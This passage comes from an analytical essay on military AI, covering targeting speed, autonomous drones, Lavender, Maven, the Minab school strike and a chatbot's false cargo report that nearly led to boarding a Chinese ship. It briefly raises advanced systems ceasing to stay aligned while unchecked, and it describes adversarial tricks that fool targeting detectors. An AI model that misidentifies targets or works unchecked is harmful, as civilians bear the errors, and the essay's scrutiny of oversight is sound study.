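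Lacey's evidence for the value of speed includes Maven, an American system that combines hundreds of data sources to find targets. He says it made targeting five times as fast, and that adding Anthropic's language model Claude brought a further tenfold increase. The Americans could then plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days, about one every four minutes. These figures measure output, but they do not show how many of the targets were correct or whether a force without people in the loop would have done better.

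If Lacey's premise about AI holds, much of his conclusion follows. Weighing one harm against another is also a cognitive task, so a commander who checked every decision would lose time without improving the decisions. How much that lost time matters depends on how long the rest of the operation takes. If an attack takes two hours to plan and eight to move troops, fuel and ammunition into place, instant planning shortens it by only a fifth. But if an artillery strike takes twenty minutes to report and approve, and the shell takes one minute to land, instant decisions cut the total from 21 minutes to one. Lacey's argument is therefore much stronger for artillery and missiles than for campaigns whose pace depends on moving troops and supplies.

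Lacey also assumes that the most advanced systems will remain aligned, meaning that they keep doing what their users intend. An army that had stopped checking them would be slow to notice if they did not. He thinks officers will still be needed, and he wants them to study war more deeply because the purpose they give the machines beforehand will matter more. His commander resembles the officer who set limits at ten in the evening, but authorises a campaign rather than fire on five kilometres of road.

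### When nobody can answer

A drone that needs an operator's permission to fire cannot fire once an enemy jams its link, however well trained or rested the operator is.

Some weapons have long worked without a link to an operator. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself since the early 1990s, according to Just Security. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, which attacked supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the Kargu-2 was fully autonomous, but its manufacturer disputes this. Drones on both sides in Ukraine can now also continue an attack after losing contact.

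How much autonomy this argument justifies depends on when the link fails. If an operator has already picked the target, the drone only has to keep following it, and a person has still decided what to hit. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 worked roughly like this, with operators flying the weapon until its final dive. The case for letting a machine choose its own targets is stronger when nobody can pick them beforehand, as with armour that may reach the bridge hours after the link goes down. Even then, the machine could hold fire, so the case depends on showing that holding fire would do more harm than the machine's mistakes. That is easier to show for the Harpy, which can find a radar by its transmissions, than for a weapon that must tell a truck from a tank in the mist.

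Jamming also makes those mistakes more likely. On the bridge road it blocked the convoy's transponder signal, so an autonomous drone would have lost what marked the trucks as friendly, and nobody could have called the drone back. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as excerpted by the Federation of American Scientists, listed "communications degradation" among the causes of failures that can lead to unintended attacks.

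### One error in many machines

Machines do not tire, but all those running the same software can repeat the same mistake. Suppose a hundred crews each have a 5% chance of mistaking a certain kind of lorry for an armoured vehicle. If they err independently, about five will get it wrong, and the chance that more than fifteen will is well under one in a thousand. Now suppose a hundred drones share software that has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that causes this mistake. The average number of errors is still five, but either all the drones make the mistake or none do. Human crews share training and rumours, so their errors are not independent either, but they rarely all make the same mistake at once.

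Shared software is also quicker to correct, because one fix repairs every drone, while retraining a hundred crews takes months. But somebody has to find the flaw first. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would help by creating a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association.

An enemy may find the flaw sooner. Engineers who capture a drone can test paint, netting and decoys against its software thousands of times until they find something that fools it, which they cannot do with a captured officer. They could then make the drones waste ammunition on decoys, or disguise a tank as something the software has learned to ignore. They might also provoke a strike on the wrong people. The Office of Senator Gallego asked the Pentagon whether it had assessed adversaries' efforts to cause or exploit such incidents in order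 to undermine American rights to use foreign bases and airspace.

Kaushal and colleagues expect that if a few operators control many machines, enemies will attack those operators, away from the battlefield if necessary. They compare this to Iraq's 1991 missile attack on an American barracks in Saudi Arabia.

### How far American policy has moved

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. "Speed wins", he wrote, and "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He mainly meant the speed at which the armed forces adopt AI, whereas Lacey is concerned with the speed of decisions in battle. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and contracts that allow "any lawful use" of them. One of his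 seven priority projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it.

The memorandum lists obstacles in testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and a monthly board can waive requirements not set by law. This increases the risk of fielding the same flaw in many machines. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's testing office to test autonomous systems against "adaptive adversaries", but the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

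Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, a four-star combatant command meant to spread autonomous and robotic equipment across the armed forces (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"*). It is separate from the regional command of the same name that US Southern Command set up in April (SOUTHCOM, 2026). The new command needs legislation, and the target date for establishing it is 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). According to a memo of 30 November, the deadline for nominating a commander is 7 January 2027, and Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

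The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which previously received about $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). All the Pentagon's drone and counter-drone requests come to about $74 billion.

None of this shows how much the machines will decide. The command's approved mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", which could include drones that a person steers for the whole flight. The Defense Innovation Unit, which will run buying competitions for autonomous warfare, says in *Autonomous Warfare* that it aims to replace "our troops in harm's way" with machines, but remotely controlled machines would also achieve that.

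A defence official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* in June 2026 that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", and that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities. But the directive allows autonomous weapons that pass senior review. In July, Just Security knew of no report that the United States had fielded an offensive weapon of this kind, but it found no official denial. One project in development, Whiplash, involves armed jet skis that could eventually become such a weapon.

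## The case that human approval is often no safeguard

Human approval is a safeguard only if the reviewer can recognise a bad proposal and reject it. Sceptics argue that reviewers often cannot, because they have seconds for each target, hundreds of targets to review, and no information beyond what the software shows them. Kahn (2025) writes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that relying on a human in the loop creates "a false sense of security".

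Human input can make things worse. Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology who is not arguing for less automation, points out that F/A-18 pilots on American aircraft carriers keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot remains responsible. However, catapult launches vary much less than lists of targets do.

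### What a reviewer has to add

Approval is nominal if the reviewer would approve a wrong target as readily as a right one. A high approval rate does not prove that approval is nominal. If software is right nine times in ten, a perfect reviewer approves 90% of its proposals, and so does someone who rejects every tenth one without looking. To tell the two reviewers apart, an army would have to mix known false targets with the real ones and count how many false targets each reviewer rejects.

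To reject a wrong target, a person usually needs knowledge that the software lacked. Petrov had such knowledge in 1983. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) contrasts him with the people involved in a recent near miss. CNN reported in September 2026 that during the war with Iran, American forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always left out their doubts about where data came from. She said AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see the sources.

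People made every decision in that case, but the officers who received the report had little in it to question. Somebody still caught the error before anyone boarded the ship. CNN did not explain how, so the incident may show one human check failing and another working.

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. This was apparently the hearing listed in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. Two of the five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, which campaign for limits on military AI. The hearing is therefore better evidence that Congress has heard this concern than of how often human approval fails.

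The Pentagon exempts a weapon from senior review if it engages only targets an operator has selected, even if the operator accepts every target the software proposes.

### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war, according to the Bloomberg report that Keating cites. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. Review time per target also depends on the number of reviewers, because several people can review different targets at once. Working around the clock, one reviewer would have an average of 1.44 minutes per target, and N reviewers would have 1.44 × N reviewer-minutes per target.

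Real reviewers sleep, and a careful army has a second person repeat the check. For a hypothetical staff of 30, the time shrinks like this:

| Working arrangement | Time for each check |
|---|---|
| All 30 work for 24 hours | 43 minutes |
| Eight-hour shifts, with ten people on duty | 14 minutes |
| The same shifts, with two people checking each target separately | 7 minutes |
| The same again, with a fifth of each shift lost to meals, briefings and handovers | just under 6 minutes |

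The calculation can also be reversed to find how many reviewers are needed. Two separate half-hour checks on each of a thousand targets take 1,000 hours of work, which is 125 people on eight-hour shifts, or about 156 if they lose a fifth of their time. A large air force could find that many people, so volume alone does not make review impossible, although it does mean that review needs a lot of staff.

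Keating does not say how many people reviewed the American targets, so the actual time per target is unknown. Planners may also have checked many of them weeks before the war. That would have given them more time, but the checks would have missed any later changes, and outdated data probably caused the strike on a school in Minab that day.

### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known allegation of rubber-stamping concerns Lavender, an Israeli army program that marks suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as possible targets. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) is based on the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked with AI targeting. They said the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war. The army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the system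 had chosen a name before they adopted its lists. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man. The officers knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases and sometimes marked people with little or no connection to either group.

At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 names takes 206 hours, so ten reviewers could finish in less than three working days. If the 10% error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 of the names were wrong. A check of the target's sex would catch a woman marked by mistake, but however long it took, it could not distinguish a fighter from a man who had nothing to do with Hamas.

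The army replied that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the legal definitions, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. The two accounts could both be accurate, since the army was describing a rule and Abraham's sources were describing what people did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024) finds them partly consistent and asks whether a second group of analysts vetted the names before they went to the team handling the strike, which would make the 20 seconds only a first look. However, The Conversation also cites an Israeli intelligence source who said in 2023 that it was "not feasible at all" for people to check every target the software produced.

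*NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, revived the argument in September 2026. It contains testimony from Israeli military personnel about AI targeting and civilian deaths, some of it already known (Overton, 2026, *What the film NAZA reveals about Israel's bombing of Gaza*). The army responded that some of the witnesses were not fully qualified to testify, and denied ever authorising a strike in which 500 civilians could be killed (Shapiro, 2026, *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*).

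Air force operations staff and military lawyers take part in targeting decisions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*. The newspaper also reported that the air force had sometimes redirected missiles in flight when civilians appeared near the target. But the army acknowledged that people make more mistakes when they have less time. Its example was the rescue of the hostage Noa Argamani in June 2024, when a vehicle carrying hostages and soldiers got stuck and the army had minutes to save them. That supports the sceptics' point about time, although an emergency rescue is very different from working through a list of names. Neither side's account includes the most useful figure, the share of Lavender's wrong names that reviewers rejected.

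Another explanation is that the fault lies in the level of confidence commanders accepted before any reviewer saw a name. The legal scholar Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak discuss Lavender in an interview whose title, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), suggests the same. Lavender scores people, and somebody has to decide how high a score makes a person a target. A strict threshold might mark 10,000 people, 3% of them wrongly, and a looser one 37,000, 10% of them wrongly. The looser threshold would then add 27,000 names and 3,400 errors. About one in eight of the added names would be wrong, and a reviewer with 20 seconds could not undo the choice of threshold.

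Abraham reports that the army approved the lists knowing that about a tenth of the names were wrong, which partly fits this explanation. The score the commanders required is still unclear, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

Ben Daniel (2026) argues in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* that the laws of war apply to attacks one at a time, so officers can find each of several thousand strikes defensible without anyone weighing the total destruction. Reviewing each strike more carefully would not solve this problem, because ministers and generals decide the scale of a campaign.

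He also recounts that, about 48 hours into the war, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was told that the air force had struck 1,500 targets and asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Approval was still limiting the bombing at that point. Ben Daniel argues that AI helped remove the limit, and notes that the army had attacked 15,000 targets by the 35th day, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. But the average over those 35 days was about 430 targets a day, compared with 750 a day in the first two days, so the comparison with 2014 supports his argument better than the trend within the war does.

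### What the sceptics want instead

People who agree that approval is weak draw very different conclusions, and some want to slow decisions down. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exclusion for urgent defence. Five seconds might let an operator stop a drone that is diving at the wrong vehicle. It would do nothing to improve the review of a list of names, since Abraham's source called himself a rubber stamp at 20 seconds a name. At five seconds each, one reviewer could clear a thousand targets in 83 minutes. The same organisation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) sets a more demanding standard, asking that operators have "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment".

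Others want to restrict what armies use AI for. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection for civilians will weaken if states substitute probabilities for legal assessment, and urges governments to clarify how existing law applies to military AI. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) goes further and calls on companies and governments to stop supplying AI for the military kill chain. A ban would remove the volume of proposals that overwhelms reviewers. But the kill chain starts with finding and identifying a target, so a ban that broad could also rule out software that warns a crew about civilians near the target.

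Kahn prefers to put the effort into testing, training and doctrine, because armies control how their people use equipment far more closely than companies control how customers use their products. The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* likewise argues that people exercise most of their control when they design a system, and that supervisors cannot reliably make up for a bad design. Writing about the Pentagon's negotiations with AI companies, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said she thinks the attention to human oversight distracts from the inaccuracy of the models.

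Testing before deployment can measure an error rate, but someone still has to decide what rate is too high. If Abraham's sources are right, the Israeli army knew Lavender's error rate and used the system anyway.

A fourth group wants to keep the idea of meaningful human control but spread it over the whole process, from design to orders to the strike. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues that people can control AI weapons in various ways, and that useful policy needs to classify those ways carefully. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, would replace "control" with "command", because they think control assumes a machine with little autonomy and a person who micromanages it. Their model is mission command, in which a commander states the purpose of an operation, sets the acceptable risk, and lets subordinates decide how to carry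 it out.

It is doubtful how far mission command carries over to machines, because it depends on mutual trust and shared understanding. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "Yes and No" to whether machines can meet several of its principles. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, suggests treating people who use opaque systems as "handlers", like those of military dogs, so that it is clear who answers for what the system does. He also warns against treating trust as a single quality, since a system may hit vehicles very reliably while taking no account of the civilians beside them. Mission command and the handler model would both let a machine do more between orders, whereas a slower tempo would make it wait for a person more often.

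### The case for better review

Defenders of human approval can reply that these failures are reasons to improve review. If reviewers have too little time, an army can hire more of them or strike fewer targets. If reviewers see only the software's conclusion, the software can show them the evidence as well. A U.S. House bill, the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), which two Democrats and a Republican introduced in July, takes this approach. For five years, it would require a commander or operator to verify each target with a secondary source, which Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes as a non-AI source.

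A second source helps more the more independent it is of the first. If ten of every hundred proposals are wrong and the second source exposes eight of them, two wrong targets remain. If it rests on the same intercepted phone call as the first, it may expose none. An army also needs records to tell whether its reviewers are catching wrong targets. Tech Policy Press' *AI warfare is outpacing our ability to control it* reports that when the US military was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used.

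The reply is convincing for strikes that a well-staffed headquarters plans over several days. It is less convincing on the bridge road, where the best second source would be a radio call to the lost convoy, but the enemy is jamming the radio. More reviewers also can't help a ship that has 90 seconds to stop a missile. In such cases the commander has to set limits beforehand or accept the consequences of holding fire.

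## Does AI give commanders a truer picture or a falser one?

Officers depend on their picture of the battlefield whether they approve each strike or set limits hours in advance, and software now assembles much of that picture. AI can reduce the uncertainty in it by searching more data, combining sensors and flagging changes. It can also hide the uncertainty, which is more dangerous than leaving it visible, because a commander who knows he is unsure can send another drone to check.

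### What software adds to the picture

Palantir's Maven Smart System, the American targeting system whose speed Lacey praises, shows data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports on one screen. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that trained software to recognise vehicles and people in drone video. That software reached Iraq and Syria in December 2017, according to Shabibi (2026, *Maven's dawn*). The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has since replaced "six, eight, ten" separate data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). A Pentagon official told a conference that more than 100,000 people use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

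In the war with Iran, Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes, according to Hudson in Foreign Policy in Focus. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that it helped planners identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East as head of US Central Command (Centcom), said that AI tools did in seconds what had taken hours or days. He added that a human always makes the final decision, according to Harding's *AI at war in Iran* (2026).

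Combining sources makes a picture more accurate if their errors are unrelated. Suppose two drones each misplace a column by about 300 metres in random directions. Averaging the two reported positions cuts the typical error to about 210 metres (300 divided by the square root of two). But if one jammer has pushed both drones' navigation the same way, the average is as far off as either report.

Software can also detect things that people miss. In 2019 American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was on the compound, and Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on the vehicle. It killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who says they were farm labourers on their way home. Shabibi recounts that the US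 military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If Barakat is right, the software helped the commander perceive the vehicle, which is the first level of situation awareness, but he still misunderstood what it was.

Tools that make data easier to search also help the other side. A Chinese company, Jing'an, says it cross-checked ship and flight data for a few days in early 2026 and located more than 100 American warships and dozens of military aircraft. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that American officials doubt such firms can penetrate stealth communications but worry about where the work is heading.

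A commander can also have a detailed picture of targets and not know how the war is going. By July 2026 Cooper had told his superiors that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, according to an Axios report cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

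### Nearly 600 flags for 90 targets

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are targets. It finds 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 5% of everything else, so it flags 90 targets and 495 harmless objects. Only 15% of the flagged objects are targets, even though the detector is right about 95% of the objects it examines. This happens because harmless objects far outnumber targets, as they do among the vehicles in a town.

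Now a reviewer as accurate as the detector examines the 585 flagged objects. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, 81 of the 90 targets and about 25 of the harmless objects pass, so 77% of the objects that pass are real targets. However, the reviewer rejects nine real targets and never sees the ten that the detector missed. A reviewer who always agrees with the detector leaves the share at 15%.

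Many reviewers fall somewhere between these two, accepting some flags without thought and judging the rest for themselves:

| How the reviewer works | Targets passed | Harmless objects passed | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with every flag | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Agrees automatically with half, judges half | 86 | 260 | 25% |
| Agrees automatically with a tenth, judges the rest | 82 | 72 | 53% |
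| Judges every flag independently | 81 | 25 | 77% |

Agreeing automatically with even one flag in ten does a lot of damage, because so many of the flags are false. Before any check, the odds that an object is a target are 1 to 99. An independent check that passes 90% of targets and 5% of other objects multiplies the odds for the objects it passes by 18 (90% divided by 5%). One check gives odds of 18 to 99. A second raises them to 324 to 99, or about 77%, but a reviewer who always agrees leaves the odds unchanged.

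A human check therefore helps when it is independent of the machine, even if the person is no more accurate. A reviewer who recognises only 70% of the targets and wrongly accepts 20% of the harmless objects still raises the share of real targets among accepted objects to 39%, provided the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's. But an expert who studies the same blurred image adds little if the blur is what fooled the software. The reviewer needs different evidence, such as another sensor, a newer picture or a telephone call.

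### Weather, camouflage and decoys

The example assumes that the detector always performs equally well. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects with about 60% accuracy, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. The software may have improved since then, so these figures are a poor guide to its current performance. But if a screen marks detections with the same box in sunshine and in mist, the commander cannot tell from the box that those made in mist are less reliable.

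Enemies also try to make detectors fail. One person quoted by Air Force Times in March 2026 said that automatic targeting in Ukraine catches fewer than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. If camouflage cut the detection rate in the example from 90% to 45%, the detector would find 45 targets and still flag 495 harmless objects, so only 8% of its flags would be real. A commander would see 540 flags instead of 585, which would hardly alert him to the change.

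An enemy can also make harmless things look hostile. In *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines* (2020), US Air Force pilot Zach Hughes cites one experiment in which a few strips of tape made a driverless car read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit, and another in which some paint led software to identify a small turtle as a rifle. Few people would make either mistake, so a human reviewer is an independent check against tricks of this kind. But an inflatable tank may fool both the software and a person watching the same video.

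An enemy's intentions are harder to detect than its vehicles. Hughes describes a wargame by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in which machines tended to treat a withdrawal meant to calm a crisis as an advantage to pursue. They tended to treat a forward move meant to show resolve as an imminent threat, and attacked. Hughes blames this on software that matches patterns and cannot imagine another mind. Language models have made that explanation, and Johnson's similar claim, out of date. A machine's reasoning about intentions is still difficult to check, because a second photograph of a tank does not show why somebody moved it.

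### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. According to GZERO Media, the US military reportedly thought it was hitting a nearby naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

Early death tolls were mostly higher than later ones. ProPublica, citing Iranian health officials, reported more than 165 dead. According to Hudson, Iranian authorities have given numbers from 155 to more than 175. Later counts are close. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives at least 157 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and at least 26 staff, and O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children.

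The United States has not officially accepted responsibility. But Cooper testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible.

Most accounts of the cause are press reports citing officials, and they agree that the intelligence was out of date. The school's building had once belonged to the base. A fence went up between them sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to the New York Times analysis summarised in Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), so some of the target data was about a decade old. According to American press reports of 19 September, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly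 coloured walls and a football pitch, and an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019. The analyst recorded them in a system with no link to the main military intelligence database. The people planning the strike seven years later lacked information that the US military already had.

According to the same reports, some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about possible targets. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If both accounts are accurate, the staff were counting on a check that Palantir did not think was its job. The 2018 images could have provided an independent check, whereas looking the site up again in the main database would only have repeated the error.

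Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the Minab school strike. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former officers and people familiar with the campaign who blame the analysts who build target lists long before a war. It adds that AI would have been unlikely to overlook the subtle changes that were missed. Both accounts could be true, since analysts may have left the school on an old list and software may then have moved it into the strike plan before anyone looked at it again.

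The role of Claude, the language model then embedded in Maven, is also unclear. The Decoder writes that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but Forecast International considers at least one published description of that role inaccurate. Erfan (2026) headlined a summary of Bloomberg's findings *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which goes further than the findings themselves, since they list flawed intelligence, old images and staffing cuts alongside overreliance on AI.

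The Pentagon had still not released its own findings on the strike when O'Connor wrote about them on 26 November. It opened an independent investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. A United Nations mission has cited grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

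Centcom, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. According to The Yeshiva World, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military also uses more public information about civilian activity and has stricter rules for updating planned targets before it authorises a strike. Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so a wrong entry stays until a person corrects it.

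Whether the new flags help depends on what analysts do with unflagged targets. Suppose 20 entries on a target list are out of date, and analysts checking every entry by hand would miss ten of them. If the software flags 16 of the 20 and the analysts keep checking the rest just as well, they miss two. If they stop checking the rest, they miss four, which is still fewer than ten. But if the software flags only eight and the analysts treat everything else as cleared, they miss 12, two more than without the software.

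### A false report about a Chinese ship

A false intelligence report that circulated across the US military in the spring of 2026 nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. CNN's account, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), relies on four anonymous sources. Centcom did not immediately comment, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026).

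Aircraft were already in the air, and two sources described armed service members preparing to board the ship, according to the CNN passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Just before the planned boarding, officials looked into the report more closely, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called the operation off. One source said the report had "almost started a war", but nobody knows how China would have responded. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

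An analyst for Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot to analyse a ship's manifest, according to a CNN report relayed in Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). Brittiney V's *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (2026), citing the same report, adds that the chatbot combined public shipping data with secret intercepts. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report.

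That second use may have done as much harm as the first. Officers trust a standard report partly because producing one normally takes work, such as listing sources and stating doubts. A chatbot can reproduce the format in seconds without that work, leaving the reader with no record of where a claim came from or who checked it. Wide circulation also creates Clausewitz's trap of agreeing reports, because three headquarters that mention the cargo may all have read the same document.

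Keating calls the incident a textbook case of automation bias. That is plausible, but it depends on how far the analyst checked the chatbot's answer, which is unknown. The officials who stopped the operation went back to the evidence instead of rereading the conclusion, as an independent reviewer should. What prompted them is also unknown, so the incident does not show that officials would catch the next false report.

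### Whether the individual's fog lifts

Even if AI improves an army's information overall, each person in it may remain as uncertain as before. Hughes argues that when a tool makes work easier, armies give each person more of it. As fighter aircraft became easier to fly, pilots also had to operate radar, then guided weapons, then electronic attack. Bomber crews have shrunk from nearly a dozen people to two.

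AI could give commanders more correct information and more mistakes at the same time. A hypothetical analyst needs half an hour to assess a report and gets 10% of them wrong. In an eight-hour shift she assesses 16 reports and makes 1.6 mistakes on average. Software then cuts her time per report to ten minutes and her error rate to 5%. If headquarters still sends her 16 reports, she averages 0.8 mistakes and has more than five hours left to telephone drone operators and look for newer images. If it sends her 48, the army gets about 46 correct assessments instead of 14, but she averages 2.4 mistakes and has no time to resolve her doubts.

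The Iran war offers some support for this. According to Harding, American forces struck 5,500 targets in the first 11 days, or 500 a day. Feldstein told O'Connor that armed forces use these targeting systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that operators have very little time to review each one. According to Erfan, Bloomberg found that after staffing cuts, staff relied on AI for work that used to take human analysts hours. American forces seem to have used much of the time they saved to strike more targets.

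It is much weaker evidence for a general rule. Nobody has published how many targets each analyst handled before and after Maven arrived, and commanders might have demanded a similar pace without it. Hughes also uses analogies, including the farming revolution and smartphones, to suggest that new tools bring new demands. But a two-person bomber crew with modern sensors may well know more about its surroundings than a crew of ten did in 1944. Hughes says only that the military "may simply demand more" of each person. A headquarters could keep the workload at 16 reports, though in wartime it would be under pressure to raise it.

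Hughes hopes that younger officers will cope better because they grew up with fake news, and cites a Princeton study in which age was a better predictor than education of how well people spotted it. But the report about the Chinese ship differed from public fake news because it reached officers through official channels and in the usual format.

### What wartime cases leave out

Cases such as Minab show how mistakes can happen, but not how often AI makes a commander's picture worse, because failures attract investigators and reporters and correct identifications rarely make the news. If Maven flagged a hundred schools and analysts removed them all from target lists, the public would probably never hear of it. GZERO Media also points out that people sometimes blame AI when there is no evidence that anyone used it.

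Failures go unreported too. Maven's part in the Barisha attack became public only in 2026, seven years later, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Shabibi says the number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms aided is still classified. Shabibi also studied Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven in December 2017, and reports that civilian harm increased, with no evidence that AI reduced it. The increase is concerning, but its timing alone cannot separate Maven's effect from that of other changes in the campaign.

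Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which copies existing practice can speed up such errors. He thinks the most important thing is whether anyone checks the result afterwards. Armies could do this by thoroughly investigating a random sample of strikes, including those that nobody complained about. If investigators examined 300 of 13,000 strikes and found no wrong target, they could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 1%, which would still allow for up to about 130 wrong targets. The investigators would also need evidence from outside the targeting database, or they would count a strike like the one on Minab as correct.

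## Do tired people supervise machines worse?

It takes effort to catch a machine's mistakes by calling the drone operator or looking for a newer image, and on the bridge road somebody has to make that effort at half past two in the morning. Clausewitz could only guess how exhaustion affects judgement, but psychologists can now measure it by keeping people awake in a laboratory, and a few have done so with people working with an imperfect machine. Their experiments mostly contradict the expectation that tired people will lean on the machine and stop checking it, but they revealed other problems that matter as much to an army.

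### Time awake, the body clock and lapses

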